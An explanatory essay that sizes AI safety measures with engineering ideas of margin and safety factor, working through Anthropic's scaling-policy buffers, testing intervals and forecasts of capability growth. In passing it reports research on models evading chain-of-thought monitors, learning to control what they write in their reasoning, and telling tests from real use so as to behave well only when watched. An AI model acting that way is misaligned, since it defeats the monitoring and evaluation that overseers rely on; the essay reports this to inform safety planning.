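# Sizing AI safety measures for capability growth their designers did not anticipate

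## What it means for a safety measure to have margin

AI safety measures are the filters, monitoring, supervision, capability tests and security that people use to prevent or detect harm from AI systems. Developers build each measure for a certain level of capability, usually that of the models they have or expect soon, and it stays in use as models improve. A measure's margin is how much the models can improve before it stops working. Engineers have long set margins for boilers, aircraft and lifts, and their vocabulary fits AI fairly well, although a language model differs from a physical load in ways that change the calculations.

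Many language models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and a second model can monitor that writing, called the chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. In August 2025 Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa tried such monitors on Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which struggled to evade them, according to METR's *Notes*, the research log of a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Such a monitor works only to the extent that a model has to write down the thinking that matters. Researchers who measure how much models can do without writing predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could do tasks this way that take a human 7 minutes by 2028, and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. If so, the change came years earlier than the people who had studied the question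 most closely expected. Anyone who still relies on the 2025 result is relying on a test of much weaker models, though the estimate alone does not prove the 2025 monitors useless on Astra.

### Load, capacity and the factor of safety

The load on a structure is the demand it has to bear, such as traffic, wind or steam pressure. Its capacity, or strength, is the load at which it fails. Designers plan for the load they expect, called the design load. The margin is the capacity minus the design load, and the factor of safety is the capacity divided by the design load. A beam that breaks at 150 tonnes and is designed to carry 100 has a margin of 50 tonnes and a factor of safety of 1.5.

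For an AI safety measure, the load is the capability of the model it has to deal with, or of the people who misuse that model. The capacity is the level of capability at which the measure stops working. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a very similar distinction for AI systems that carry out AI research. It calls the supervision such work needs "oversight demand" and the ability to supply it "oversight capacity", and it focuses mainly on the gap between demand and the oversight actually achieved. Achieved oversight can fall short of capacity, for example when a company has a good monitor but leaves it off to save money.

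Engineering codes require widely different safety factors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a factor of 1.5 for transport aircraft. Designers apply it to the limit load, which the matching helicopter rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the US regulations, define as "the maximum loads to be expected in service". The American engineering society ASME lowered its factor for pressure vessels from 4.0 to 3.5 in 1999, according to the Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000). The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factor of Safety Suspension Means* requires a factor of at least 7 for the ropes of special access lifts.

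The aircraft factor of 1.5 is low because aircraft must be light and because aerospace engineers remove so much uncertainty by other means. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, list what the factor has to cover: loads above the limit load, the bending they cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover analysis errors, weak batches of metal or misdrilled holes, which engineers have to catch through competent calculation, statistical testing of alloys and quality control. The pressure vessel code has traditionally required less of the designer, who sizes the wall for the basic stress and relies on the factor and some rules for design details to cover higher local stresses. For lift ropes, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes*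 counts only the maximum static load, so the factor must also cover the jerk of starting and stopping and years of wear. The required factor varies with rope speed.

The safety factors for lifts and aeroplanes cover different unknowns, so a factor of 7 for a lift and 1.5 for an aeroplane does not mean the lift is nearly five times as safe.

A safety factor can also mislead when it is calculated with the wrong load. The European lift standard uses the force in the rope when the car is stopped at the lowest landing. In *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes*, Shen, Shen and Lu describe a lift that meets the standard by this calculation but probably falls short of the required factor when the car is elsewhere. They propose using the position where that force is greatest instead.

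Zipay and colleagues trace the 1.5 safety factor to practice rather than theory. American designers nominally used 2.0 in the 1920s, and the Air Corps made 1.5 a formal requirement in 1934, when aircraft of roughly that strength were already flying safely. AI developers can't rely on a similar record, because each new generation of models has capabilities that no earlier safeguard has been tested against.

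### When load and strength both vary

Real beams differ from one another, and so do the loads on them. The factor of safety ignores this scatter. Structural engineers account for it with the reliability index:

reliability index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, so the index is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If strength and load are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a standard table converts the index into a probability of failure.

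Let strength be 150 ± 15 and load 100 ± 20. The means are 50 apart, the combined spread is √(225 + 400) = 25, and the index is 2, which corresponds to failure in about 2.3% of cases. Now raise the mean load by 20%, to 120, and leave the spreads alone. The index drops to 30/25 = 1.2 and failure rises to about 11.5%. A fifth more load has produced five times as many failures, while the factor of safety has only slipped from 1.5 to 1.25. Other changes to the same design have these effects:

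| Change | Strength | Load | Index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load up 20%, its spread growing in proportion | 150 ± 15 | 120 ± 24 | 1.06 | 14.5% |
| Load doubles | 150 ± 15 | 200 ± 20 | −2 | 97.7% |
| Spread of the load halves | 150 ± 15 | 100 ± 10 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

The last row matters when choosing between more strength and better measurement. If the spread comes from not knowing the load, better tests can narrow it. In this example, halving the spread helps as much as raising the strength from 150 to about 169.

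Zipay and colleagues use a simpler version, in which only the load varies and every airframe breaks at its rated strength. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5 standard deviations, or about 3 chances in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, or about 13 in a million. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 therefore cuts structural weight by 4% but makes failure four times as likely. Probabilities this small depend heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail, and they offer the method only to illustrate how sensitive reliability is to the factor.

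Spacecraft designers accepted a safety factor of 1.4 and compensated for the lost strength with launch-day software updates to control ascent loads, flight restrictions on re-entry, and instruments to check the structural models against real flights. Such checks become outdated when conditions change. On the Space Shuttle's third mission, the wind changed between the last balloon measurement and the launch, and one spot on the wing was slightly overloaded, though inspectors found no damage.

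### Units for the capability of a model

Engineers measure loads in newtons or pascals. AI has several candidates for a unit, all of them partial.

Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with its old training methods, so it counts both added computation and better methods. If a developer uses four times as much computation, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. It measures what went into a model, so a safety team can't tell from it which abilities the model gained. It also excludes anything users add after training.

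Time horizon is a closer measure of what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The horizon is not a sharp limit. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed around a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A filter designed on the assumption that the model could do nothing over two hours would have missed many such tasks that it could do every time. Someone who can try repeatedly also needs much less than a 50% success rate.

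The measurements are also rough. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

Any such test depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. Before its main test, METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives the model tools, and fixes spurious failures. A tester who does too little of this underestimates the ability that the safety measure must withstand.

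*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Time horizons, taken literally, would make the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 larger than all previous progress in AI. If Lewis is right, the factor of safety has the same problem, since a ratio needs a true zero as well as equal steps. "This monitor holds up to 1.5 times today's capability" has no meaning until somebody specifies the measure, and a different measure will give a different number.

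For some safety measures, hours of expert effort can describe both what a safeguard withstands and what an attacker is willing to spend. The UK government reports that expert testers at its AI Security Institute took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. This unit isn't constant, however, because an attacker with a better AI assistant gets more done in an hour.

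### How the load differs from traffic on a bridge

Traffic on a bridge might grow by a few per cent a year, whereas METR puts the long-run doubling time of AI time horizons at six to seven months, which means three- to fourfold growth a year. The growth rate can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Safety factors from structural codes were not designed for growth this fast or this changeable. In the worked example, a single doubling raised the chance of failure from 2.3% to 97.7%.

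The load on a safety measure can also rise after the test, because people routinely add to AI models once they have been tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, and that fine-tuning (a further round of training on a narrower set of examples) and added tools keep changing the risk. A supplier may also update the model without its customers' control, so they cannot count on certifying a fixed design. An experiment METR reported in April 2026 bears directly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Its researchers fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples in which the model followed instructions about its reasoning. After this very limited training, the models' average score for controlling what they wrote in their reasoning on unfamiliar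 tasks tripled, from 2.9% to a still low 8.8%.

The load may also work against the measure. Unlike wind on a bridge, people who want to misuse a model look for the weakest point in its safeguards, and a model with aims of its own might too. In November 2026 METR described an experiment on 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models can increasingly tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that behaved well only when it spotted a trap would put a lighter load on the measure in tests than in real work. METR had also found, in October 2025, that small models can learn to evade larger monitors.

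An adversary that seeks out the weakest point undermines the reliability index as well as the factor of safety. The index treats load and strength as independent, but such an adversary makes the load depend on the strength, so a high average strength gives little assurance of safety.

### Margin in strength and margin in time

Margin in strength is a distance on some scale of capability. Several AI companies' policies include this margin as a safety buffer between the test score that triggers action and the level of ability that worries them. Margin in time is how long growing capability takes to cross that distance. It needs to be longer than the lead time, which is the time between deciding that a stronger measure is needed and having it work.

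If the load doubles every D months, a factor of safety F lasts D × log₂F months. Suppose, setting Lewis's objection aside, that the load on a measure rises in step with time horizons and doubles every 6.5 months. An aircraft's factor of 1.5 would then last just under four months, a pressure vessel's 3.5 about a year, and a lift rope's 7 about a year and a half. Each doubling of strength adds only 6.5 months. A developer who has a factor of 1.5, needs six months to build a replacement, and starts on the day the old measure enters service will be about two months late. To avoid the gap, the developer could raise the factor to 1.9, cut the lead time to under four months, or slow development until the load doubles only every ten months or so.

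A structure with too little margin fails under load. In March 1966, a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up in the air over Gotemba, Japan, after meeting turbulence well beyond its design limit. An overloaded wing fails visibly, but a monitor or capability test may keep returning clean results after models have outgrown it, and its users may not learn that it has failed until harm occurs.

Too much margin is a burden every day, whether or not the load ever comes. For AI, the burden is refusals of harmless requests, later releases, and staff time that a weaker measure needed more. Excess margin is also hard to remove. Zipay and colleagues report that engineers budgeted $10,000 for each pound of weight they removed from Apollo and $50,000 a pound for the Shuttle. People can also stop checking when the safety factor is generous. Some spacecraft engineers came to treat a factor of 2.0 as a reason not to test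 a structure at all. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because extra strength cannot make up for a wrong idea of where the load goes.

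## The safety buffers in AI companies' policies

Several AI companies publish policies on when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's first version stated the margin of its capability tests as a number, so outsiders could work out whether it was large enough. Anthropic removed that number 13 months later and its fixed interval between tests in 2026.

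Anthropic's policy pairs each capability threshold with a set of safeguards. A model would cross one early threshold if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and another if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the company's security measures, which required the company to notice when a model was approaching a threshold.

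### A 6x buffer and a 4x interval

Developers can't test a model continuously. A serious test takes time, partly because testers may have to fine-tune the model first, and meanwhile the training run goes on. A model could therefore cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic's scheme for preventing this had four steps:

1. Testers design each test to raise the alarm early. They aim for a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the capability threshold, which gives a safety buffer of 6x.
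2. They test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run. They also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.
3. If no alarm goes off, training continues.
4. If one does, Anthropic switches on the next level of safeguards. If those aren't ready, it pauses training and investigates how dangerous the model is.

Suppose a model would reach the threshold at 600 units of effective compute, and testers use a 6x buffer, which sets the alarm at 100. They test the model at 99 units, and the alarm doesn't go off. They test again after a 4x increase, at 396 units, and the alarm goes off, but the threshold is now only about 1.5x away. In general, the margin left in the worst case is the buffer divided by the testing interval, here 6 ÷ 4.

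The remaining 1.5x only has to last until the test is finished and training stops, not until someone has built better safeguards, because the model no longer grows after training stops. Such a small remainder could therefore be enough, but the scheme depends heavily on the promise to pause.

Anthropic also expected that more dangerous levels might need a test every 2x. With a 6x buffer, that would leave 3x in the worst case, the same as doubling the buffer to 12x and keeping the 4x interval. More frequent tests take up staff time, while a larger buffer sets off the alarm, and possibly a pause, much earlier.

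If a model that set off an alarm really was close to the threshold, Anthropic planned to keep training paused until it had defined the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and senior staff would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had suggested, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers, though it expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

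Anthropic could also conclude that the alarm had been too sensitive, so that the true buffer was larger than 6x, and write new tests. Some provision of this kind is reasonable, since early tests are bound to be crude, but this one left the decision to the company that a pause would hurt.

The weakest part of the scheme was the link between the 6x buffer and the tests. For the ability to act autonomously, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert 2 to 8 hours, such as building a simple worm that spreads across poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would count as a warning sign. Anthropic said the 50% pass mark implemented the buffer, but it gave no calculation showing that a model passing half of these tasks was 6x below the threshold. The true figure could have been 2x or 20x. To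 find out, testers would have had to run the tasks on a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate from the results.

### How long the buffer lasts

The formula for how long a factor of safety lasts also works for a buffer, with yearly growth in place of a doubling time:

days = 365 × log(buffer) / log(growth per year)

A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative example. If computation and the efficiency of methods each grow 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x a year. Doubling that rate of progress would produce two years' growth in one, or 81x. An earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), estimated growth of about 35x a year for 2018 to 2024: 4.2x from computation, 2.8x from better algorithms, and 3x from improvements after training. The last factor was an informal guess. Without it, the estimate is about 12x,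 not far from the later footnote's 9x.

| Growth per year | Full 6x buffer lasts | 4x interval takes | Remaining 1.5x lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 298 days | 230 days | 67 days |
| 35x | 184 days | 142 days | 42 days |
| 81x | 149 days | 115 days | 34 days |

Doubling the rate of progress halves all the times in the table. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full round of testing in about a month. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows 1.2x in that month. If progress is twice as fast, which means 81x a year, it grows 1.44x and uses up nearly all of the 1.5x buffer before anyone has made a decision.

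The three-month tests leave more of the buffer intact if growth is smooth. At 9x a year, effective compute grows only 1.7x in three months, so in the worst case about 3.5x of the buffer would remain, or about 206 days. The 4x rule would matter only if growth exceeded 256x a year.

The 67 days in the table come from an average over many models. Growth isn't smooth, however, because a company trains one large model and then another, and a single training run can use up the same margin in less than half the time. If a run lasts 90 days with the same hardware and methods throughout, the model's compute quadruples between about day 22 and day 90, and the last 1.5x takes 30 days.

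Progress may also have sped up by roughly the factor in Anthropic's footnote. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR's uncertainty range is wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If the old rate was 9x a year and METR's measure of capability tracks effective compute, the remaining 1.5x would last between 22 and 52 days.

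Outsiders will find it hard to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

### Improvements after training

After a training run is stopped, people can still improve the model with better prompts and tools. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) measured such improvements on the same scale as the safety buffer by estimating how much more training computation would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to more than 5x the training computation, and some to more than 20x. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning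 typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training.

A new technique worth 5x would bring a model with a full 6x buffer to within 1.2x of the threshold. The same technique would take a model with only 1.5x left past the threshold by more than a factor of three. A technique worth 20x would exhaust either buffer.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Its 2023 thresholds already counted anything a model could do with additional training and tools costing up to 1% of the original training, and testers were supposed to use techniques close to the best available. Only techniques that the testers missed, or that were invented after the test, would therefore use up any of the buffer. Benchmark gains also vary a lot from task to task, so a method that gives a 20x gain on mathematics problems may do little to help someone culture a virus.

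Even so, a 6x buffer looks small, because it had to absorb up to 4x of growth between tests, and a single good idea could then use up the rest. In 2023, Anthropic suggested that higher levels might need a larger buffer because of the pace of improvements after training. A pause by the developer does little to help, because other people can keep improving a model that is on sale or has been stolen.

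The 2024 policy dealt with this more directly by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately well-resourced group could use. Anthropic said it left headroom for the months after testing, in case somebody improved the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or stole it. It didn't say how large this headroom was, and admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

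### Why the numbers disappeared

Google DeepMind took a similar approach in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to leave an adequate safety buffer, but the company didn't say how large that was. A 6x buffer like Anthropic's wouldn't have been enough, because 6x growth between tests would use up all of it. Google DeepMind later replaced the fixed interval with regular testing, and said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress made its buffer inadequate. That is a sensible way to respond to a changing growth rate, but outsiders have no figure for judging whether the buffer is adequate.

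Anthropic revised its scheme in October 2024. It kept the 4x interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and removed the 6x buffer. Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed teams into running frequent tests when they could have been doing more thorough ones and improving their methods. It also wrote that the science of testing was not "mature enough to make confident predictions" about the buffer's precise size.

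Anthropic had also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). The latest tests had finished three days late. Some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, the testers hadn't designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

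The three days hardly matter, because at 9x a year effective compute grows by less than 2% in that time. The missing elicitation could matter much more, since Davidson and colleagues found large gains from such techniques, although Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated its models. The lapse over the buffer is the most serious for the scheme itself, because it means that nobody had turned the 6x buffer into a test for at least one kind of risk. Anthropic judged the danger minimal while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

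If Anthropic had only lengthened the interval between tests to six months, the margin would have shrunk, but outsiders could still have calculated it. They no longer can, because Anthropic also removed the buffer. At a steady 9x a year, effective compute grows 3x in six months, so the old buffer would still have left a margin of 2x in the worst case. At 35x a year, the 4x rule would have required a test after 142 days, before the six months were up.

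In its place Anthropic put a burden of proof. When a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, the company had to make a positive case that the model was still far enough below every threshold. The case had four parts:

- an account of who might misuse the model and how
- tests showing that it lacked the necessary skills
- evidence that a realistic attacker couldn't draw those skills out, which meant testing versions without safety training
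- an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next round

If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It could also allow less than 4x of further training for a model just below a threshold.

This approach has an advantage over a fixed ratio because the margin grows with the testers' uncertainty, so the stronger safeguards take effect sooner when testers know less. Anthropic used the rule in 2025 for Claude Opus 4, before tests had shown that the model needed the extra protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the rule, along with the interval of 4x or six months.

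The disadvantage is that somebody has to decide what counts as far enough. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It also said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Under a strict reading of the 2024 rule, that difficulty would be a reason to assume the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not make that assumption. It separately published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

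### Arguments and reports in place of a buffer

Later that month Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has neither a safety buffer nor an interval measured in effective compute. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, its current safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. For each threshold, the policy recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

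Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that it couldn't say in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would then be enough, and it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. The second was that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

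Williams and Freund were critical at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger, and a report that describes high risk while defending a release won't be as convincing. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the published reports. They add that if competition is the underlying problem, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation.

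On balance they came to prefer the new version. They had never thought a pause very likely, and since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They also note that the old version gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring expensive safeguards or a pause. A safety buffer strengthens this incentive because it brings those consequences earlier, when the danger is still uncertain and a warning is easiest to explain away.

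Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but dropping the pause requires a larger margin. In the 2023 scheme, 1.5x could be enough because training would stop. If training continues, the margin has to cover the whole lead time of the next safeguards. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that security against theft by governments would probably take several years of planning. Two years of growth comes to 81x at 9x a year and more than 6,500x at 81x a year. No test can give a trustworthy warning that far ahead, so a developer that doesn't pause has to start work on the safeguards well before any warning.

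Anthropic has replaced required safeguards at higher levels with a public roadmap of safety goals, such as research projects on unusually strong security. Williams and Freund see this as an improvement on the vague standards of earlier versions, because outsiders can check specific near-term goals. But the goals aren't binding. Anthropic had previously required itself, at higher thresholds, to protect against theft by governments, but this protection is now among the recommendations for the whole industry.

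Risk Reports also go out of date quickly. Since July 2026 a report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so the information can be about seven months old before it is replaced. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows 3.6x in that time. At 81x a year it grows about 13x, more than twice the original buffer. Anthropic reduces this gap with extra analyses between reports. It must provide one when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model, the requirement applies only if Anthropic itself decides that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and the analysis is due within 30 days of that decision.

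Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case on misalignment on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It lists as a limitation that abilities might change suddenly with scale, which is the kind of surprise a buffer is meant to absorb. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the first outside review of such a report, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

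METR published this disagreement on November 5, 113 days after the date in question. If effective compute grew 9x a year, it would have doubled by then. At 81x a year, it would have grown almost 4x, which was a full evaluation interval under the old policy. Outside review can correct a company's judgement, but at this speed the company may already be working with much stronger models when the correction arrives.

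In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) independently scored twelve of the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores cover entire frameworks, so they are only indirect evidence about the buffers.

### A threshold that is itself a speed

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the growth rate itself. Under the 2024 policy, a model would cross it by causing two years of average progress in one year, which Anthropic put at about 1,000x in effective compute (35 × 35, rounded down). Version 3.4 still refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, but its illustrative figure is 81x. Much of the difference comes from whether the baseline includes improvements after training. Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026. The definition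 now compares progress with the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and it requires that automation plausibly account for much of the acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to make usable.

When a developer crosses this threshold, any buffer measured in effective compute lasts half as long, just as the developer needs stronger safeguards. To keep the same warning time, a company would have to square its buffer, from 6x to 36x, or test far more often.

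In November 2026 Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. The day before it told the regulator, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already argued from METR's findings that Anthropic was past the threshold. Counting expected progress partly serves as a safety buffer because it makes the declaration come earlier, but nobody can say how much earlier.

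On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.1 of the policy had explicitly left the company free to pause even where the policy didn't require it. The pause keeps the newest models away from most people who might misuse them, but it doesn't by itself slow training or the use of those models in Anthropic's own research, which is where the acceleration comes from.

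## Forecasts of AI progress, and a test that ran out of hard tasks

Anyone who sizes an AI safety measure has to estimate how capable models will be while it is in use. Forecasters have made numerical predictions of this kind, and enough of them can now be checked to show how large the errors were. Most of the large errors about AI's abilities were underestimates, though some were overestimates.

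### Predictions from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered forecasts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 people. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the predictions. Four of them concerned AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

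| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a probability of 9% happen now and then, so no single row is strong evidence. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four outcomes. They weren't independent, because underestimating how fast language models would improve was enough to get all four wrong. Likewise, if a developer sizes several safety measures from the same forecast and it is too low, all of them will be too weak.

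The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. American electricity planners found in the 1970s that they, too, had overestimated growth.

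Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. A rule of "no change" also did about as well as individuals, though it would have done very badly on the AI tests. Extending the trend is a sensible way to start a forecast about AI, but the tournament provides little evidence about how well this works when the trend changes.

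### Predictions for 2025

People who followed AI closely made more accurate forecasts, though over a shorter period. AI Digest asked 421 of them to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose scores were published while the survey was open.

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
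|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

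RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches a human expert baseline. SWE-bench Verified has problems in real Python software, Cybench has tasks from professional hacking contests, OSWorld has simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath has extremely hard mathematics problems.

The organisers recruited most of the forecasters on X and through a newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Even with these views, the forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, where they expected the best model to fail 38% of the tasks and it failed only 18%. They overestimated progress on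 SWE-bench Verified. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later.

This group may have forecast better than the one in 2022 only because it had to look just one year ahead and o3 had recently shown how fast scores could rise. The o3 announcement moved the forecasts a lot. On FrontierMath, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median from after it was about 10% too high.

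Forecasters' reasons help explain why some forecasts were too high and others too low. On SWE-bench Verified, they argued that companies trained hard for this test and that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of a test's range. Both points were reasonable, but all the models Epoch AI had tried had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve more than all of them combined. On Cybench, some forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might bring more scrutiny.

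The revenue forecast was the least accurate, at little more than half the true figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains a shortfall of about 1.4x, and underestimating growth explains another 1.4x. An outdated starting figure can therefore cause as much forecast error as a wrong growth rate.

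Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They had doubted that a model could give real help to people with only basic training. They gave 60% and 65% chances of increases in the ratings for hacking and autonomy, which also occurred. These ratings are closer than a mathematics score to what a safety measure has to withstand, but forecasters have much less data on them from which to extrapolate.

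More than a third of the respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. These ranges did so 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. On the questions with the largest underestimates, the forecasters were also overconfident.

### How fast time horizons have grown

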